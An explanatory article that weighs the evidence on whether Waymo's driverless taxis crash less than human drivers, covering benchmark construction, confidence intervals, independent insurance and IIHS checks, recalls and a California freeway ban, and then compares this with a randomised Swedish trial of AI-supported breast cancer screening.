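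Waymo therefore publishes crash rates per mile next to a human benchmark, which its researchers build from police records and traffic counts. The comparison is difficult mainly because the two records count different things. Until 2025, federal rules made the company report almost any contact, while people leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo's researchers therefore compare only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. For injuries of any severity, they also multiply the human count by 1.47, because if 32% of injury crashes go unreported, 68 reported crashes represent 100 real ones. They make no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

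The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a taxi company's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the taxis with the first figure would make them look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

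Finally, the comparison has to cover similar roads. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. The researchers then weight each area by how much the taxis drive there. Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 1.6 crashes per million miles. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, weighting the human rates to match gives 3.4. Because this weighting can double the benchmark, it deserves as much scrutiny as the crash counts.

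### Three serious crashes where people would have had 58

The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, or 55 fewer. The unrounded reduction is 94.8%, so 55 must be 94.8% of the expected number, which makes that number 58 and leaves three that happened. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

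| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small count, so chance could have changed it considerably. If the taxis' true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.62, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a 95% interval of 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. This interval treats the figure of 58 as exact, but that figure has errors too, which come mainly from the choice of method and would not shrink with more miles.

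The count of three could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only when a police report confirms the severity. It marks cases as unknown until it has the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

### Checks from outside the company

Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify crashes. Federal rules require the crash reports, and anyone can download them, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo. A minor injury such as a sore neck is easy to misclassify, but if Waymo's record were really no better than that of human drivers, the company would have had to conceal about 55 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

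The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo taxis, which had covered about 50 million miles. The taxis' rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%).

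The method requires judgement, but the researchers made two choices that count against Waymo. They treated every "maybe" as a yes, and they didn't raise the human figure to account for crashes that people should have reported but didn't. However, they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures.

Their results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes. The San Francisco comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's benchmark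 better matches its own driving, but the taxis' latest rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower than the IIHS rate corrected for unreported crashes.

Insurance claims record crashes without relying on the police. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's taxis led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, according to Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. These figures are 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers in the same places. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the taxis were compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which suggests that being new cars with good brakes explains little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re carried out this work with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

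Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles in 2025. Reviewers can check whether the methods suit the question, but they rely on the same company data.

### Why the same miles say much less about deaths

The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes.

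Waymo's taxis had been in two fatal crashes by the end of June 2026 and have been in one since. In January 2025, a person driving a Tesla caused a collision in San Francisco that involved at least five vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after running into a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of the three crashes, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

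It is tempting to score this as no deaths, but the human benchmark also includes drivers whom somebody else hit. A fair comparison counts both sides the same way:

| Kind of crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for Waymo's rate, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 1% to 15% |
| Death | about 6 | 2 | 4% to 120% |

The second interval includes 100%, so these figures can't rule out that the taxis are in fatal crashes as often as people are. A fleet with exactly the human rate would be in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The expected number of crashes is also rough, because the IIHS rate includes driving on faster roads than the taxis mostly use. If the right number were four, a fleet no better than people would be in two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

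Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. It has driven nearly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that distance would have been enough only if there had been no deaths. If the distance and both counts doubled, to four fatal crashes against 12 expected, the interval would run from 9% to 85% of the expected number, which would show an advantage. In June, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so doubling the distance would take up to 16 months, and by then the taxis would be running different software.

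In the meantime, Waymo's researchers have reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal the kinds of fatal crashes that only software would cause.

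### Changing software and chosen roads

All these figures combine many versions of the software. Jang argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly, so Waymo's risk in mid-2023 was not the same as its risk in mid-2024.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles dominate its total because its fleet has grown so fast. Its figures allow a partial check of the latest miles. The previous data release, covering 220 million miles, reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies 50 expected and three observed. The next 51 million miles added about eight expected crashes and, so far, none observed. The rule of three gives a reduction of at least about 60% for that quarter alone. This is good evidence that the taxis have not become much worse,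 though far weaker evidence than the full record.

A single release is harder to judge, because a system that drives no better than people would still have about a one in three chance of completing its first 5 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo therefore uses other methods to decide whether to deploy a release, including simulation and a formal safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough).

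The Los Angeles Times gives about 57 reported crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of this widely reported fall comes from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the most trivial contacts, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

The record also covers only the places where Waymo has chosen to drive. None of its five main cities has much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Matching the benchmark to the same areas corrects for much of this when the question is whether the taxis are safer where they operate now, but it doesn't show how they would do in Boston in January. Jang, who studies insurance pricing, calculates that even in a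 city with Waymo service, an estimate should give the city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and take the rest from the wider pool.

The taxis can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations, so the crash record measures the software and staff together. That combined record is the right measure for deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it doesn't show how well a neural network drives unaided.

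### The average driver and the attentive one

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare driverless taxis either with how people do drive or with how well they could. A city that replaces ordinary traffic with driverless taxis needs to know how they compare with people's actual driving, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one needs to know how it compares with driving well.

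Nobody can answer the second objection from crash records, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo instead uses simulation to compare its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. But the crash figures do allow a rough test. Attentive drivers would need 85% fewer serious crashes than average to match the taxis at the cautious end of the interval, even though drunk and distracted drivers would still run into them. Some drivers may be that good, but the objection holds only if the gap between them and everyone else is very large.

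### Do automated vehicles crash differently?

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) This method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show who crashes more often. For example, if a fleet has the same number of rear-end crashes but half as many of every other kind, rear-end crashes will make up a larger share of its total.

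The study compared 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports on human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle, such as hitting a pole, was 19% to 56% as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large. Automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle from behind.

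The single-vehicle result is firmer than the turning result. A language model sorted the crashes using the companies' descriptions, and checks against coded data suggest that its mistakes made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it is. No coded data could directly confirm the turning result. The descriptions can also be misleading. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result.

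Waymo's rates show a similar pattern. Its taxis were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of the human benchmark's. One possible explanation is that the taxis brake in ways that surprise the driver behind. After a crash in Denver in August 2026, two drivers blamed a Waymo for stopping without reason, while the company said the taxi had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited one of the drivers for following too closely. The IIHS results suggest that such braking is not a large problem overall, since other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's taxis 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. However, there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be chance.

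Crash severity is hard to compare because about half of the driverless vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless vehicles with passengers, it was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its counts include injuries to anyone, inside or outside the taxi, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. Its 82% reduction in crashes that set off airbags is therefore good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of its advantage.

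### When the record says only that something failed

The companies black out parts of nearly all their crash descriptions, and sometimes the whole text. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study how such missing detail affects claims about reliability. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or stops it. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one.

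Suppose it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two harmless false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the number of failures, all four could have been false alarms or all four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad extend conservative Bayesian inference, the method that looks for the least favourable prior belief, to such records. They find that even cautious use of the coarse log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

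Recording the type of failure is difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The log records only what happened after the braking, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the simulation may be wrong.

### What only the road revealed

Waymo tested its software before and during its service on a scale that no human driver could match. It describes the combined experience on roads and in simulation as hundreds of human lifetimes. The taxis still failed in real use. In December 2025, the company recalled about 3,000 of them after several had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because taxis were driving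 into flooded streets. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 taxis because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The department said this happened despite the corrections made after similar incidents in May. The ban doesn't affect city streets (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

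Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent construction-zone incidents and that the taxis hit nothing, so the incidents would not add to the crash rates even if those included freeways. But the regulator called them an imminent hazard to workers. Both judgements are reasonable because they use different criteria for failure. Three taxis also made the same mistake at one site, as one would expect from copies of a single system.

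### A randomised trial of breast screening

Crash researchers adjust for differences they can measure, such as the streets where the cars drive. They can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. A randomised trial avoids this problem because assigning treatments at random makes the two groups alike, on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report such a trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned women who came for routine screening to one of two groups. In the first group, two radiologists read every X-ray, which is the usual practice. In the second, software first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those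 with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancer.

The researchers then waited to see which women developed an *interval cancer*, one that doctors diagnose between screenings. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer. The numbers of cancers below follow from these and from the percentages:

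| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Number found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |

In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. Interim results had also shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

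Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 82 cases against 93, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the number by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Reports that the software reduced interval cancers by 12% therefore overstate the result. The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can greatly reduce the amount of reading without missing many more cancers.

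The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because of the randomisation, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers, apart from any difference due to chance, would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours found usefully early, and others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, but both kinds raise the percentage equally.

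According to epocrates, the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive and fewer large tumours, which gives some support to the more hopeful reading. But these differences come from subgroups of only 82 and 93 cases.

### Two teams, not a model against a doctor

At least one radiologist read every examination in both groups, so the trial measured the whole screening procedure. Its result combines the accuracy of the software, the effect of its advice on the radiologists, and the benefit of reserving second readings for the riskiest cases. The trial can't separate these three factors or show how well the software would do alone.

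Evidence on the software alone comes from running it on stored X-rays, which is the screening version of mass testing. The patients' records show who turned out to have cancer. For example, in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software on the earlier X-rays of 429 Swedish women who later had an interval cancer.

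*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* did this for a whole region of Denmark, with 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers. The researchers set the software to raise about as many false alarms as the first of the two radiologists who had read each case. It then found 1,273 of the cancers, and the first radiologists had found 1,291. The totals are almost equal, but they are made up differently:

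| Cancers | First radiologist | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Diagnosed later, as interval cancers | 39 | 117 |

The software missed more of the cancers that the screening programme had caught, but found three times as many of those the programme had missed. The software and a human reader are therefore more useful together than two readers who miss the same cancers. The result also shows a bias in tests on stored cases. If the software flagged a small tumour that both radiologists had overlooked, the test counted it as a false alarm unless doctors diagnosed the cancer within two years. Testing the software on more old X-rays would not remove this bias, because the information needed to correct it was never in the records.

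Stored cases also can't show how radiologists will respond to the software's advice. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, but the result may not carry over to the clinic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them with cancer. Radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers in the original screenings. In the study, where cancer was common, the participating radiologists caught 81% without the software and 75% with it. They also raised far more false alarms than in the clinic, though fewer with the software than without it.

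That experiment suggested that AI support would make radiologists miss more cancers. In the Swedish trial, where cancer was as rare as it normally is, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The two studies also differ in other ways, including how work was divided between the software and the radiologists, so the frequency of cancer may not fully explain the different results.

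Driving has had no comparable trial. A company with both human drivers and driverless cars could assign ride requests to them at random, which would balance weather, time of day and route between the two groups. But at the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, its human drivers would have to drive about 48 million miles to reach an expected total of ten such crashes.
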